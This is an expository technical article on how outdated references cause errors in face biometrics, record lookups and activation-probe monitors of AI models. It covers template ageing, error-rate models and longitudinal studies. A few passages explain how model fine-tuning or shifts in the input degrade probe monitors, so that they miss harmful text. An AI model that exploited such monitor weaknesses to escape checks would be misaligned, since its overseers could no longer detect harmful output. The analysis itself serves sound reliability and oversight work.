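# Stale reference data and identity change as causes of failure in deployed AI systems

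## Stored references and how they go out of date

Many automated systems make decisions by comparing something new with something stored. A border gate compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph. An election office compares the voter roll with citizenship records. Engineers who run an AI model may compare its internal state with examples labelled months earlier to catch harmful output. The stored item, called the reference, describes its subject as of the day it was captured. People age, change their names and become citizens, and developers retrain their models. If nobody updates the reference, the comparison can begin to give wrong answers even though the software still works as it did at the start.

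### From enrolment to decision

A face check begins with enrolment, when a camera photographs the person and software turns the picture into a template, a list of numbers. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides that software into three parts. A detector finds the face, then crops and shrinks it, often to as little as 112 by 112 pixels. A feature extractor, now a neural network, computes the template from those pixels. A comparator scores how similar two templates are. When the person returns, the system makes a second template from a new picture and compares it with the stored one. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system treats the two pictures as the same person. The system's owner sets that threshold, often on the vendor's advice.

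People easily mistake the score for the probability that two pictures show the same person. Developers choose their own scales (one runs from 0 to 1, another from 0 to 19,000, another from 2 to 3), and no standard governs them. A low score doesn't prove that the faces belong to different people, because a badly focused picture of the right person also scores low.

A record lookup follows the same four steps (enrol, store, compare, decide). Suppose an election office wants to find non-citizens on its roll. Enrolment and storage happened years ago, when a licensing or immigration agency recorded that a person was not a citizen. The office now compares each voter's name and date of birth with the agency's records, and flags the voter if enough fields match. The flag is correct only if the record belongs to that voter and is still true. A face gate does not need to check whether its stored template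 is still true, because the template records only what somebody looked like.

Activation probes are less familiar. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. To build a probe, engineers label texts as harmful or harmless, run them through the model, record the activations and fit a small classifier that separates the two groups. The simplest classifier multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. Labelling and fitting correspond to enrolment, and the weights are the stored reference. The probe computes the same sum for each new text and flags the text if the sum exceeds a threshold. A probe used this way is one kind of monitor, a system that checks an AI model for unwanted behaviour.

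A probe's weights depend on the model whose activations the engineers recorded, just as a template depends on the network that computed it. The National Academies mention that a template may include its network's version for record-keeping. Owners can use a newer network to enrol everybody again without calling anyone in, but only if they kept the original photographs. Likewise, engineers can run labelled text through any later model, but weights fitted to the old model may no longer work.

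### Counting the errors

To measure such a system, testers collect two sets of scores. Genuine scores come from two samples of the same person, impostor scores from samples of two different people. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that the system wrongly rejects, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor comparisons that it wrongly accepts. Ellavarason and Rathgeb (2013), in *Template Ageing in Iris Biometrics*, give formulas that amount to the following for a threshold t:

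FNMR(t) = 1 − (genuine scores above t ÷ all genuine scores)

FMR(t) = impostor scores above t ÷ all impostor scores

In an invented example, five genuine comparisons score 92, 85, 78, 66 and 48, and five impostor comparisons score 55, 34, 27, 19 and 12.

| Threshold | Genuine rejected | FNMR | Impostors accepted | FMR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 50 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
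| 70 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal, here 20% at a threshold of 50. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random genuine score is higher than a random impostor score or, for a probe, that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. The ten scores here, five genuine and five impostor, make 25 genuine–impostor pairs. The genuine score is higher in all but one (48 against 55), so the AUC is 24/25, or 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

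Suppose the five enrolled people age, and every genuine score drops by 20 points while the impostor scores stay the same. At the old threshold of 50, the FNMR doubles to 40%. The AUC falls to 0.88. The EER is still 20% because a tester can now balance the two error rates at a threshold of 40, but a deployed gate keeps its threshold of 50. If all ten scores fell by 20 points, as might happen after a software change, the AUC would not change, yet the gate would still reject two of its five enrolled users. A study that reports only EER or AUC can therefore miss a failure that users notice immediately.

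The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795-1, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), requires testers to report the false non-match rate (FNMR) together with the false match rate (FMR) at the same threshold. It also separates the FNMR from the false reject rate, which includes people from whom the system could not obtain a usable sample. For a single attempt, the false reject rate equals F + FNMR × (1 − F), where F is the share of failed captures. With 2% failed captures and an FNMR of 3%, about 4.9% of rightful users are rejected.

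### One comparison or a search through many

Everything so far concerns verification, in which a person claims an identity and the system makes one comparison with the reference for that identity. In identification, the system compares a new sample, the probe image, with many or all of the stored references and returns a list of candidates, without anyone claiming an identity. Police use identification to put a name to an unknown face.

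The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) explains that a search of this kind usually has one setting for how many top matches to return and another for the threshold, the minimum score that counts as a match. Without a threshold, the search always returns a top candidate, even when the right person is not in the database, because the software simply scores every reference and sorts the scores. According to the National Academies, criminal investigators typically search without a threshold, so the software alone has a false positive rate of 100% on people who are not in the database. In those cases, a human reviewer has to reject every name on the list.

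The National Physical Laboratory tested the face search used in Britain's Police National Database on about 180,000 reference images. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who had a reference image. A threshold of 0.9 eliminated false positives in the 3,914 searches for people who had none, but it also reduced the share of people with a reference image whom the software found to 91.9%.

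The risk of a false positive also grows with the number of references searched. Most search software makes N separate comparisons, one per reference. *Relating 1:1 results to 1:N applications*, from the US standards institute NIST, points out that such a search gives a false positive unless every comparison scores below the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of a false positive is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate of a single comparison. An FMR of one in 100,000 looks excellent for a door lock, but with 180,000 references it would give a false positive in about 83% of searches for people who are not in the database. Independence is an approximation, and a sizeable minority of search algorithms do not compare each reference separately.

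A stale reference causes different errors in verification and in search. In verification, an old template that no longer resembles its owner fails to match, and the system refuses the owner entry. In a search, the owner's entry drops down the list and someone else's rises to the top, so one person's outdated reference can lead to an accusation against another.

### What changes while the reference stays fixed

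A person's biometric traits can change after enrollment. Faces age, fingers get scarred, and surgery can alter a nose. These changes usually cause false rejections, because they lower the scores from comparing people with their own templates. They mostly leave impostor scores alone, since they generally don't make a stranger more similar to the template. ISO/IEC lists dozens of influences, including beards and swimming, and notes that such problems usually raise the false non-match rate (FNMR) or the rate of failed captures, though poor images sometimes also produce spurious matches.

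Biometric testers call the effect of time "template ageing". ISO/IEC defines it as the "change in error rates" caused by changes over time in the biometric characteristic or in its presentation, meaning how the person offers the face or finger to the sensor. An older definition, which Ellavarason and Rathgeb trace to a 2002 guide by Mansfield and Wayman, used the word "increase" and also included changes in the sensor. Grother (2014), in *Biometric Ageing*, gives a much narrower definition used at NIST, which covers only irreversible changes to healthy anatomy that make genuine scores degrade steadily as time passes. A drooping eyelid counts under both the ISO/IEC and NIST definitions. Growing careless about looking into the lens counts under ISO/IEC's but not NIST's, and a worn-out camera counts only under the 2002 definition. Researchers who disagree about whether a body part "ages" are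 therefore sometimes measuring different things.

The facts in a record may change, as when a non-citizen naturalises, a court withdraws a warrant, or a debtor pays. The office can then find the right entry for the right person and still rely on outdated information. FNMR and FMR do not capture this mistake because they measure only errors in deciding whether two items belong together. An outdated record of non-citizenship leads to a false accusation, while an outdated record of eligibility lets through somebody who is no longer eligible. False accusations are the more likely error in citizenship checks because far more people acquire a citizenship than lose one.

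In demographic drift, the population changes even if each individual stays the same. A system's overall error rate is an average over the people it serves, so it changes with the mix of people. At a threshold of 0.8, the National Physical Laboratory measured false positives in 0.04% of searches for White subjects who were not in the database and 5.5% of searches for Black subjects who were not in it. If 90% of the people searched for were White and the rest Black, the overall rate would be about 0.6%. With equal numbers of each, it would be about 2.8% on the same software, database and threshold. Demographic drift can raise or lower the error rate, depending on who arrives and who leaves. Growth in the database alone increases false positives, unless its owner raises the threshold and accepts more misses.

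Finally, the monitored model or its context may change. Fine-tuning can shift the activations that accompany harmful text, and users may switch to another language or to much longer conversations than those in the labelled examples. The probe's scores may then fall, causing it to miss harmful text, or rise, causing many false alarms. The probe can also lose the ability to distinguish harmful text from harmless text, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

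Machine-learning researchers sort such cases under two broader terms, distribution shift and concept drift. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use, such as older faces, a different mix of travellers, or conversations in Hindi instead of English. Concept drift is a change over time in the correct label for a given input, or in how inputs relate to labels. The naturalised voter is an example, because the name and date of birth stay the same but the correct answer changes. A model update also causes concept drift for the probe, which works only with activations. The text and its correct label stay the same, but the relation between the activations and the label changes. An operator can often notice distribution shift by looking at the inputs alone, but under concept drift the inputs may look normal, and the problem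 may go unnoticed until someone checks the answers again.

### What each kind of evidence can show

We can derive from theory how errors must grow if, say, genuine scores fall at a steady rate, but we need data to know whether the scores do fall that way.

Long-term measurement, which follows the same people for years, gives the most direct evidence of how quickly stored references go out of date, but it is easy to spoil. ISO/IEC describes a speech collection whose organisers took the recording equipment apart halfway through and rebuilt it from the original wiring diagram. The frequency response changed slightly, which divided the data into two sets. Logs from working systems cover far more people than a laboratory can retain, and Grother urged operators of airport gates to keep scores and dates for this purpose. However, some software saves a sample only when it matches, so its logs omit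 the failures needed to study ageing.

In a controlled experiment, the researcher identifies a cause by changing one thing, such as the model behind a probe, and holding the rest constant. The experiment does not measure how often that cause occurs outside the laboratory.

Auditors check a system's real decisions against better information. They can measure what share of the flagged voters were citizens, but seldom how many non-citizens the system missed, because hardly anyone investigates the people it didn't flag. A case report describes a single failure, often in more detail than any audit, and proves that the failure can happen. It can't provide a failure rate, because nobody has counted how often the same system was right.

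## Statistical models of how error grows with time

When genuine scores fall at a steady rate, wrongful rejections increase slowly at first and then faster. Most genuine scores start well above the threshold, so a small drop pushes few of them below it. The same drop some years later pushes many more below it, because by then far more scores lie just above the threshold.

### From falling scores to rejected people

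Suppose the genuine scores at time t after enrolment follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t), the usual measure of spread. The operator sets the threshold τ to give a chosen FMR, and τ can stay where it is as long as impostor scores do not change. The FNMR is the share of genuine scores below τ, so

FNMR(t) = Φ((τ − μ(t)) ÷ σ(t))

Here Φ(x), the normal distribution function, is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. If the mean falls by r a year, then μ(t) = μ(0) − rt.

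In a hypothetical system, the mean genuine score starts 3 standard deviations above the threshold, which gives an FNMR of Φ(−3), or 0.13%. The mean then falls by 0.1 standard deviations a year. After ten years it is 2 standard deviations above the threshold, and the FNMR is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. Reducing the distance between the mean and the threshold by a third has made the error rate 17 times as high.

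That calculation assumes everyone changes at the same rate. Suppose instead that people's rates vary around the average of 0.1 a year with a standard deviation of 0.1 a year, independently of their starting scores. Over ten years, the differences in rate contribute a standard deviation of 10 × 0.1 = 1. Independent variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, and the FNMR is Φ(−2 ÷ 1.41), or about 7.9%.

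| Years since enrolment | FNMR if everyone falls by 0.1 a year | FNMR if rates vary around zero | FNMR if rates vary around a fall of 0.1 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| 20 | 16% | 9% | 33% |

If some people's scores rise and others' fall, so that the average stays flat, the FNMR still grows about 13-fold in ten years. A study that finds no average trend has therefore not shown that the error rate is stable. If scores instead fall by an average of 0.1 a year, with the rate varying between people, the sixth of people whose scores fall fastest account for about two-thirds of all rejections at ten years.

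Real differences between people can be as large as the ones in this example. Venkataswamy, Imtiaz and Schuckers (2025), in *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition*, tested two matching programs on 276 children. With one program, scores fell by an average of 0.6 to 0.7 points a month, while the standard deviation of the children's individual rates was 0.8 to 1.2 points a month. Kessler, Henniger and Busch, in *Fingerprints, Forever Young?*, found individual changes but no common trend in 20 people's fingerprints over up to 12 years, though the sample was too small to rule out a small trend.

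A falling match score causes no errors while it stays well above the threshold. *Iris Recognition Performance in Children* (2021) estimates a fall of about 1.09 points a month, which would take a score of 387 down to 348 in three years, still high enough for the software to declare a match.

The formula also assumes that impostor scores do not change. Friedman, Stern and colleagues (2020), in *Why Temporal Persistence of Biometric Features Is So Valuable for Classification Performance*, tested something close to this by generating artificial measurements that varied in how repeatable they were from one session to the next. When measurements were less repeatable, genuine scores fell and spread out, but impostor scores did not change. In real recordings of eye movements and walking, genuine scores behaved the same way, but impostor scores became somewhat less spread out. The two eye-movement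 sessions were about 20 minutes apart, so this is evidence about unstable measurements in general, not about years of ageing.

Over longer periods, the assumption that impostor scores stay stable holds for some devices and fails for others. Harvey, Campbell and Adler collected fingerprints between 2006 and 2013 for *Characterization of biometric template aging in a multi-year, multi-vendor longitudinal fingerprint matching*. For each sensor, they measured how much of the variation between visits in the separation of genuine and impostor scores came from changes in the impostor scores. The share ranged from 0.07% to 26%, so they moved the threshold to hold the false match rate constant. If an operator leaves the threshold alone, the false match rate may change as well as the false non-match rate.

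### The mixed-effects model

To estimate μ(t) and σ(t), researchers fit a linear mixed-effects model to repeated scores from the same people. With image quality as the only covariate (an additional measured influence), the model for person i's j-th comparison is

score = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Q + u₀ᵢ + u₁ᵢT + ε

- β₀ is the population intercept, the average score at enrolment for an image of reference quality.
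- β₁ is the population slope, the average change in score per unit of elapsed time T.
- β₂ is the effect of image quality Q. Researchers add similar terms for pupil size, sex or a change of equipment.
- u₀ᵢ is the individual intercept, the amount by which person i's scores start above or below the average.
- u₁ᵢ is the individual slope, the amount by which person i's rate of change differs from the average.
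- ε is the remaining variation from one attempt to the next.

With image quality held constant, the mean in the FNMR formula is β₀ + β₁T, and the spread comes from the other terms:

σ²(T) = Var(u₀) + 2T × Cov(u₀, u₁) + T² × Var(u₁) + Var(ε)

In the invented system, Var(u₀) and Var(ε) sum to 1, Var(u₁) is 0.1² = 0.01, and the covariance is zero. A positive covariance would mean that people with high initial scores tend to decline more slowly, and the spread would grow faster. Many summaries of ageing studies give only β₁, which is not enough to calculate an error rate.

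Ordinary regression pools all the scores regardless of whose they are, which can reverse the sign of the trend. *IREX VI*, a reply by Grother, Matey and Quinn to critics of NIST's iris study, illustrates this with two imaginary people. In a numerical version, Ann scores 60, 59 and 58 in years 0, 1 and 2, and Ben scores 90, 89 and 88 in years 6, 7 and 8. Each person's score falls by a point a year, but a single line through all six scores rises by about 4.6 points a year because Ben's scores are higher and come later. A model that gives each person a separate intercept avoids this error.

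The choice of covariates can also change the estimated effect of ageing. In logs from NEXUS, a Canadian trusted-traveller programme, Grother and colleagues could not distinguish the rate of iris change from zero until they added pupil dilation to the model. Adding a covariate can also hide ageing. If skin loses elasticity with age and gives worse fingerprint images, a model that holds image quality constant leaves that effect out of its estimate of ageing.

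Some researchers model errors directly instead of scores, and their choice of scale can change the result. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared four programs that recognise people by their typing rhythm. Over seven weeks, the EER of the most accurate program, a neural network, rose from 14.6% to 25.5%, while that of a simple distance measure rose from 21.0% to 33.1%. The distance measure had the larger increase in percentage points (12.1 against 10.9), but the neural network had the larger increase in odds, the ratio of errors to correct decisions (2-fold against 1.9-fold). A linear model of the errors showed no difference in ageing rate between the two programs, but a logistic model, which works in odds, suggested that the neural network aged faster.

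Both scales are valid, but an operator who has to staff a help desk will care about percentage points. In the invented system, a drop of one standard deviation adds about 2 points to an FNMR of 0.13% but almost 14 points to one of 2.3%, so the starting level matters greatly. Parkinson and colleagues also recalibrated the threshold for every interval, so their error rates leave out any harm from an outdated threshold.

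### Age at test, age at enrolment and elapsed time

Researchers would like to know whether scores fall because the template is old or because the person is. A linear model cannot separate the two, because

age at test = age at enrolment + elapsed time

Suppose scores fall by 1 point for each year after enrolment, and age has no effect. Someone who enrolled at 30 and returns at 40 has lost 10 points. Suppose instead that elapsed time has no effect, but each year of age at test lowers the score by 1 point and each year of age at enrolment raises it by 1 point. The same person loses 40 points and gains 30, again a net loss of 10. Both models predict the same change for every combination of ages, so no amount of data can show which is correct. Statisticians call this the age-period-cohort identification problem. Choosing between the models requires an assumption from outside the data, for instance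 that an adult's age at enrolment has no effect of its own.

An operator deciding whether to enrol people again does not need to resolve the ambiguity. Both accounts predict a gain of 10 points if the 40-year-old enrols again, the first because the elapsed time returns to zero and the second because the age at enrolment rises by ten years. The ambiguity does matter to anyone trying to determine whether a body part is permanent.

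Venkataswamy and colleagues described this problem and compared models that each contained two of the time variables. They still concluded that the falling scores from one program reflected the children's development and not template ageing. Part of their argument treats elapsed time and "biological age change" as separate variables, but they defined the latter as age at test minus age at enrolment, which is the elapsed time. The two differed in the data because the researchers recorded ages in whole years and intervals in months. A difference due to rounding cannot be used to determine which variable caused the decline.

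### Visits that differ and people who leave

All the scores from one visit are affected by the same conditions. If a sensor gets scratched between the first visit and the last, later scores fall for everyone, and the study overestimates ageing. Habituation, in which people learn to use the device well, raises later scores and leads to an underestimate. Temperature, humidity and lighting can bias the estimate in either direction, depending on which visits had the better conditions. These effects can easily exceed the effect of ageing. *IREX VI Temporal Stability of Iris Recognition Accuracy* (Grother, Matey, Tabassi and colleagues, NIST, 2013) reports that iris scores differed by 0.02 between frequent and infrequent users of a border system, while its estimated ageing rate would change them by only 0.003 in ten years.

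Harvey and colleagues cancel biases from individual visits by comparing samples both forwards and backwards in time. They assume that each score is the sum of a true score, a bias from the enrolment visit, a bias from the verification visit and random noise. The method requires people to both enrol and verify at every visit. In a hypothetical example, the true score is 80 for two samples from the same visit and 76 for samples from different visits, so ageing lowers the score by 4 points. A worn sensor at visit 2 also lowers scores by 6 points when that visit's samples are used for verification and by 2 points when they are used for enrolment.

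| | Verified at visit 1 | Verified at visit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enrolled at visit 1 | 80 | 70 |
| Enrolled at visit 2 | 74 | 72 |

Comparing only the two scores for the original template gives a loss of 10 points. The corrected estimate is half of (70 + 74 − 80 − 72), or −4, which matches the true loss of 4 points. The method assumes that the software gives the same expected score whichever sample came first, and that conditions shift all scores equally. With one of the sensors, genuine scores seemed to reach an upper limit, so they could not all shift by the same amount.

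When researchers know what changed and when, they can add the change to the model as a covariate. In the typing study, participants moved from university computers to their own in week 5 because of a COVID-19 lockdown. Parkinson and colleagues estimated that the switch raised the chance of an error by 0.5 percentage points. Separating the switch from ageing is difficult, though, because every interval of four weeks or more spanned the switch, and only intervals of one to three weeks occurred both with and without it. The longest interval, seven weeks, occurs only once in an eight-week study, between the first week and the last, so anything unusual about those two weeks directly affects the estimate for that interval.

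Survivorship bias makes ageing look milder than it is, because people whom a system keeps rejecting stop using it and their low scores disappear from the data. Suppose that, in the hypothetical system with an FNMR of 7.9% after ten years, everyone whose scores fall by more than 0.2 a year has left. Among those who remain, the FNMR is 3.2% and scores fall by an average of 0.07 a year instead of 0.1. A mixed-effects model reduces this bias if it includes the earlier scores of people who later left, because those scores show a gradual decline. It can't do this for people whose scores collapsed between two visits.

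NEXUS gates log a score only after a successful attempt, and travellers who give up can use another route. Grother and colleagues argue that a trend would still appear in the logs before a traveller's last success. They also cite their critics' calculation on other data, in which removing the worst scores lowered the estimated ageing rate by about 15%. That figure covers only missing scores, and the effect of missing travellers could be larger or smaller.

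### Where the normal, linear model breaks down

An error rate of 0.13% depends entirely on the lowest genuine scores, where a normal curve is least likely to fit. In the children's iris study, 26 of the 276 children produced all the failures, mostly with blurred or partly covered images. A normal curve fitted to all the children's scores describes such a small, unusual group badly.

A straight line can also mislead. Grother and colleagues defend using one because almost any gradual change looks straight over a short enough period, and their logs covered at most nine years. That is reasonable for adults within the period studied, but it doesn't justify extending the line for decades. Children are harder to model because their skulls grow at an uneven pace. Bahmani and Schuckers (2022), in *Face Recognition In Children*, estimated that one program's scores fell by 0.033 a year in children,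 compared with 0.011 and 0.004 in two collections of adult photographs. A line fitted to a child's scores would keep falling at the same rate after the child had stopped growing.

Abrupt change violates both assumptions. Suppose that nobody in the invented system ages, but 2% of users have an operation that lowers their scores by 5 standard deviations. The population mean falls by 0.1, as much as in one year of gradual ageing. That year of ageing would raise the FNMR from 0.13% to 0.19%, but the operations raise it to 2.1% because the system now rejects nearly everyone who had one. NIST's definition of ageing excludes injury and disease, so the rate in its 2013 iris study does not apply to a traveller who has just had eye surgery.

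## Face recognition in adults and children over years

An adult's match scores against an old photograph fall by roughly 0.10 to 0.14 standard deviations a year. With good commercial software, the scores start high enough to stay above the match threshold for about ten years. Children's photographs stop matching much sooner. Most of the evidence on adults comes from police photographs, because few other institutions photograph the same people repeatedly over many years.

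### Repeat police photographs

Lacey Best-Rowden and Anil Jain of Michigan State University analysed 147,784 photographs of 18,007 repeat offenders, taken by the sheriff's office of Pinellas County, Florida, between 1994 and 2010. Everyone was at least 18 and had at least five photographs spread over at least five years. *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging*, by Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain, reports that similarity scores between photographs of the same person fell significantly over time, but 99% of people stayed above the match threshold for 6.5 years at a false match rate of 0.01%, and for 8.5 years at 0.1%. With a different face-matching program and 5,636 people from another law-enforcement agency, the figures were 5.5 and 8 years.

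In 2017 the three researchers repeated the analysis on the Pinellas photographs with a newer version of the same vendor's matcher. They also added 82,450 photographs of 9,572 people from the Michigan State Police, and a second matcher built on a neural network. They compared each person's first photograph with all the later ones and fitted a mixed-effects model with elapsed time as the only covariate. These are the results at an FMR of 0.01%:

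| Matcher | Photographs | Yearly fall in genuine scores (standard deviations) | Years for which 99% of people stay above the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First vendor, old version | Pinellas | 0.136 | 6.5 |
| First vendor, new version | Pinellas | 0.143 | 10.5 |
| First vendor, new version | Michigan | 0.108 | 9.5 |
| Second vendor, neural network | Michigan | 0.104 | 5.5 |

The first two rows cover the same people, who aged by the same amount, so the four extra years must come from the software. The new version's scores fell at about the same rate as the old version's, but had further to fall before reaching the threshold. Calculated from the model's estimates, the threshold lies about 1.8 standard deviations below the average genuine score for the old version and about 2.8 below it for the new one.

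The 99% refers to people's fitted trend lines, and a single photograph can score well below its owner's line. In the Pinellas data, scores varied slightly more between photographs of the same person than starting levels varied between people. For the new version, including both kinds of variation in the FNMR formula gives a rejection rate of about 1.7% per attempt after 10.5 years. This figure is rough because Deb and colleagues found that the leftover variation around the trend lines did not follow a normal curve.

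Photograph quality mattered most for the neural network. Assuming average-quality photographs in the model raised the network's figure from 5.5 years to 8.5, but raised the figure for the first vendor's matcher by only a year on the Michigan photographs and not at all on the Pinellas ones. The shorter figure is safer for an operator with many poor photographs to plan on. Both matchers' scores also fell faster for White people than for Black people. Women scored lower than men with the first vendor's matcher, but about the same with the network. Deb and colleagues suspect this difference comes from the mix of people in the matchers' training data.

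### Searches over 18 years

NIST has tested far more software on far more people, but it counts missed searches rather than estimating a rate of ageing. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million newer ones, some taken 18 years later. They set each threshold so that 1% of searches for people who were not enrolled returned a match.

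Misses rose steadily as years passed. Over the ranges tested, elapsed time increased misses considerably more than enlarging the database to 12 million people did. The choice of algorithm mattered even more. The best algorithms missed fewer people after 18 years than middling ones did after four.

Old photographs are also one reason why strict thresholds make algorithms miss more people. In searches of 12 million recent photographs with no threshold, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first about 0.1% of the time. When Grother and colleagues set a threshold that let only one in a thousand searches for unenrolled people return a false positive, even the two best algorithms missed 3% to 5% of enrolled people. That threshold has to exclude twins and lookalikes, so it also excludes pairs of photographs of the same person that score low because of ageing or poor image quality.

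NIST has kept updating the test. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, the February 2023 edition ranked algorithms separately on police photographs taken at least 12 years apart and border photographs taken at least 10 years apart. The French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that its newer entry made over 40% fewer errors on NIST's visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry. This overall figure could reflect better handling of old photographs, poor ones, or both.

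*Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk (Grother, 2026), compares old and new programs on the same two pictures of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. To accept the pair, a 2014 program from Cogent would have needed a threshold so low that it also accepted 48% of impostor pairs, compared with 0.2% for a 2014 program from NEC. With programs from 2024 and 2025, fewer than one impostor pair in two million would score as high as the Lennon pair. Because every program compared the same pictures, the whole gain came from the software, but one pair is not enough to estimate an error rate.

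Grother, Ngan and Watson plot the error rates of one developer, Rank One Computing (now ROC), over time in *State of the Art in Biometrics*. At a false match rate of one in a million, its false non-match rate fell from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023. ROC says that vendors' error rates fell exponentially until 2022 and have fallen only linearly since. It asks whether the remaining errors on police photographs come from twins, poor images or mislabelled data.

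Grother lists very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injury as the remaining causes of error. He says that a face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent, the picture is good and unmanipulated, and the stored photograph is "not more than X years old", with some exceptions such as twins. He gives no value for X, which depends on the software, the threshold and the person's age at enrolment. The NIST results also don't show whether the newest networks' scores fall more slowly over time or only start further above the threshold.

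### Studio photographs and binary templates

Police photographs vary in lighting, camera and pose, which makes the effects of ageing hard to isolate. Researchers at the Biometric Evaluation Center (BEZ) near Bonn, Germany, avoided most of this variation by photographing volunteers in a fixed studio. In *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,476 frontal photographs from a pool of 492 people, taken between June 2022 and February 2025.

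In the study, two commercial matchers and two open-source ones produced no false rejections, and their only false matches were 24 comparisons between identical twins. A person's first photograph gets a perfect score when compared with itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first commercial matcher's scores were below that perfect score by an average of 0.009 in the first year, 0.015 in the second and 0.016 in the third. The lowest score in this analysis was about 0.93, above the 0.755 that the study called a realistic threshold.

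Much of that small fall is probably not due to ageing. Two photographs of the same person score below 1 even when taken a minute apart. At least a quarter of the first-year values are exactly zero, which is what comparing the first photograph with itself gives. Without those values, the average drop in the first year would be at least 0.012, leaving very little further decline by the third year. Schulz and colleagues found that scores fluctuated more in the short term than they fell over the whole period.

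They nevertheless conclude that the decline "aligns closely" with the European Union's rules for renewing identity cards. The commercial matcher's figures don't support this. Even if ageing caused the whole drop of 0.0155, the matcher's average score would take about four decades to reach 0.755 at that pace. The open-source programs' scores fell faster, but extending a straight line from under three years of data to a decade is guesswork, especially when only 264 comparisons come from the third year.

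*Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti, 2025) covers a much longer span of people's lives than the previous study, but with much less control over the photographs. It examines templates of only 64 or 128 bits, which systems with little storage, such as smart cards, can compare by counting the bits that differ. The researchers made the templates from AgeDB, a public collection of photographs with verified ages. For each of 566 people with photographs from at least three ages, they fitted a line to the number of differing bits over time. The median person's templates drifted by 1.36 bits per decade with 64-bit templates and by 2.57 bits with 128-bit ones.

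The paper concludes that shorter templates are more stable. However, templates of both lengths drift by about 2% of their length per decade, and an operator would normally allow more differing bits in a longer template. The 128-bit templates also had a lower equal error rate (EER) in every age group.

The study is small and uses uncontrolled photographs, and its reported figures are also inconsistent. The article's introduction gives slopes of 1.06 and 2.27 bits, which differ from those in the results. The article also reports that the system accepts less than 1% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1%, which would be worse than guessing and is hard to reconcile with EERs of 2% to 5%. The slopes are a plausible first estimate of the drift, but Ganmati and colleagues have not shown how many extra rejections the drift causes.

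### Children

As a child grows, the jaw and the middle of the face grow more than the braincase, so the eyes, nose, mouth and chin move relative to one another. Rescaling the picture corrects for the increase in size but not for the change in proportions. In adults, the skull changes little, and aging mostly affects the skin, fat and weight. Singh and Schuckers, in *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition*, note that networks built for adults may therefore not always suit children.

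The longest of the controlled child studies ran for eight years. In *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age*, Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers (2024) used 3,831 photographs of 330 children aged 3 to 18, which their group took every six months in local schools. This collection extends the one that Bahmani and Schuckers used. The study compared the photographs with MagFace, a publicly available neural network, at a fixed threshold of 0.45, which gave an FMR of 0.1%. The table shows the share of genuine comparisons that MagFace accepted, with the number of children in brackets.

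| Age at enrolment | 0.5–2 years later | 2.5–4 years later | 4.5–6 years later | 6.5–8 years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–5 | 97.8% (88) | 96.3% (65) | 86.7% (55) | 63.1% (20) |
| 5.5–7 | 97.9% (133) | 95.2% (82) | 85.9% (63) | 80.2% (43) |
| 7.5–9 | 98.3% (161) | 95.7% (99) | 85.7% (88) | 65.6% (51) |
| 9.5–11 | 98.9% (141) | 95.4% (112) | 88.7% (89) | 75.5% (39) |
| 11.5–13 | 99.7% (114) | 95.8% (65) | 89.2% (41) | 72.2% (4) |
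| Average of the groups | 98.5% | 95.7% | 87.2% | 71.3% |

Acceptance drops by about 3 percentage points between the first two periods, then by 8 and then by 16. A steady fall in scores would produce the same pattern, so the larger drops don't necessarily mean that something happens to children's faces after the fourth year. If the scores follow a normal curve, the average genuine score in the four periods is 2.2, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6 standard deviations above the threshold. That is a fairly even loss of about 0.27 standard deviations a year, roughly twice the rate in the police photographs. The comparison is loose because the software and pictures differ, but it agrees with Bahmani and Schuckers's finding that children's scores fall faster than adults'.

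Singh and colleagues report that recognition over the longest gap held up best for children who enrolled at 5.5 to 7 and worst for those who enrolled at 3 to 5. The groups are too small to establish that order. The article's 95% confidence intervals are less than 6 points wide, even for the group of four children, which suggests that the calculation treated several photographs of one child as independent evidence. Treating each child as one unit could make the intervals several times as wide. The overall decline is better supported, since it appears in every group, and weighting the groups by number of children changes the final average only from 71.3% to 71.9%.

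A stricter threshold rejects many more genuine pairs. Across all time gaps, MagFace accepted 95.5% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.1% but only 82.3% at 0.01%. Results also depend on the software. Singh and colleagues cite a study of 919 children in which FaceNet, an older network, accepted 83.8% of genuine pairs a year apart and 59.8% after three years, at an FMR of 0.1%.

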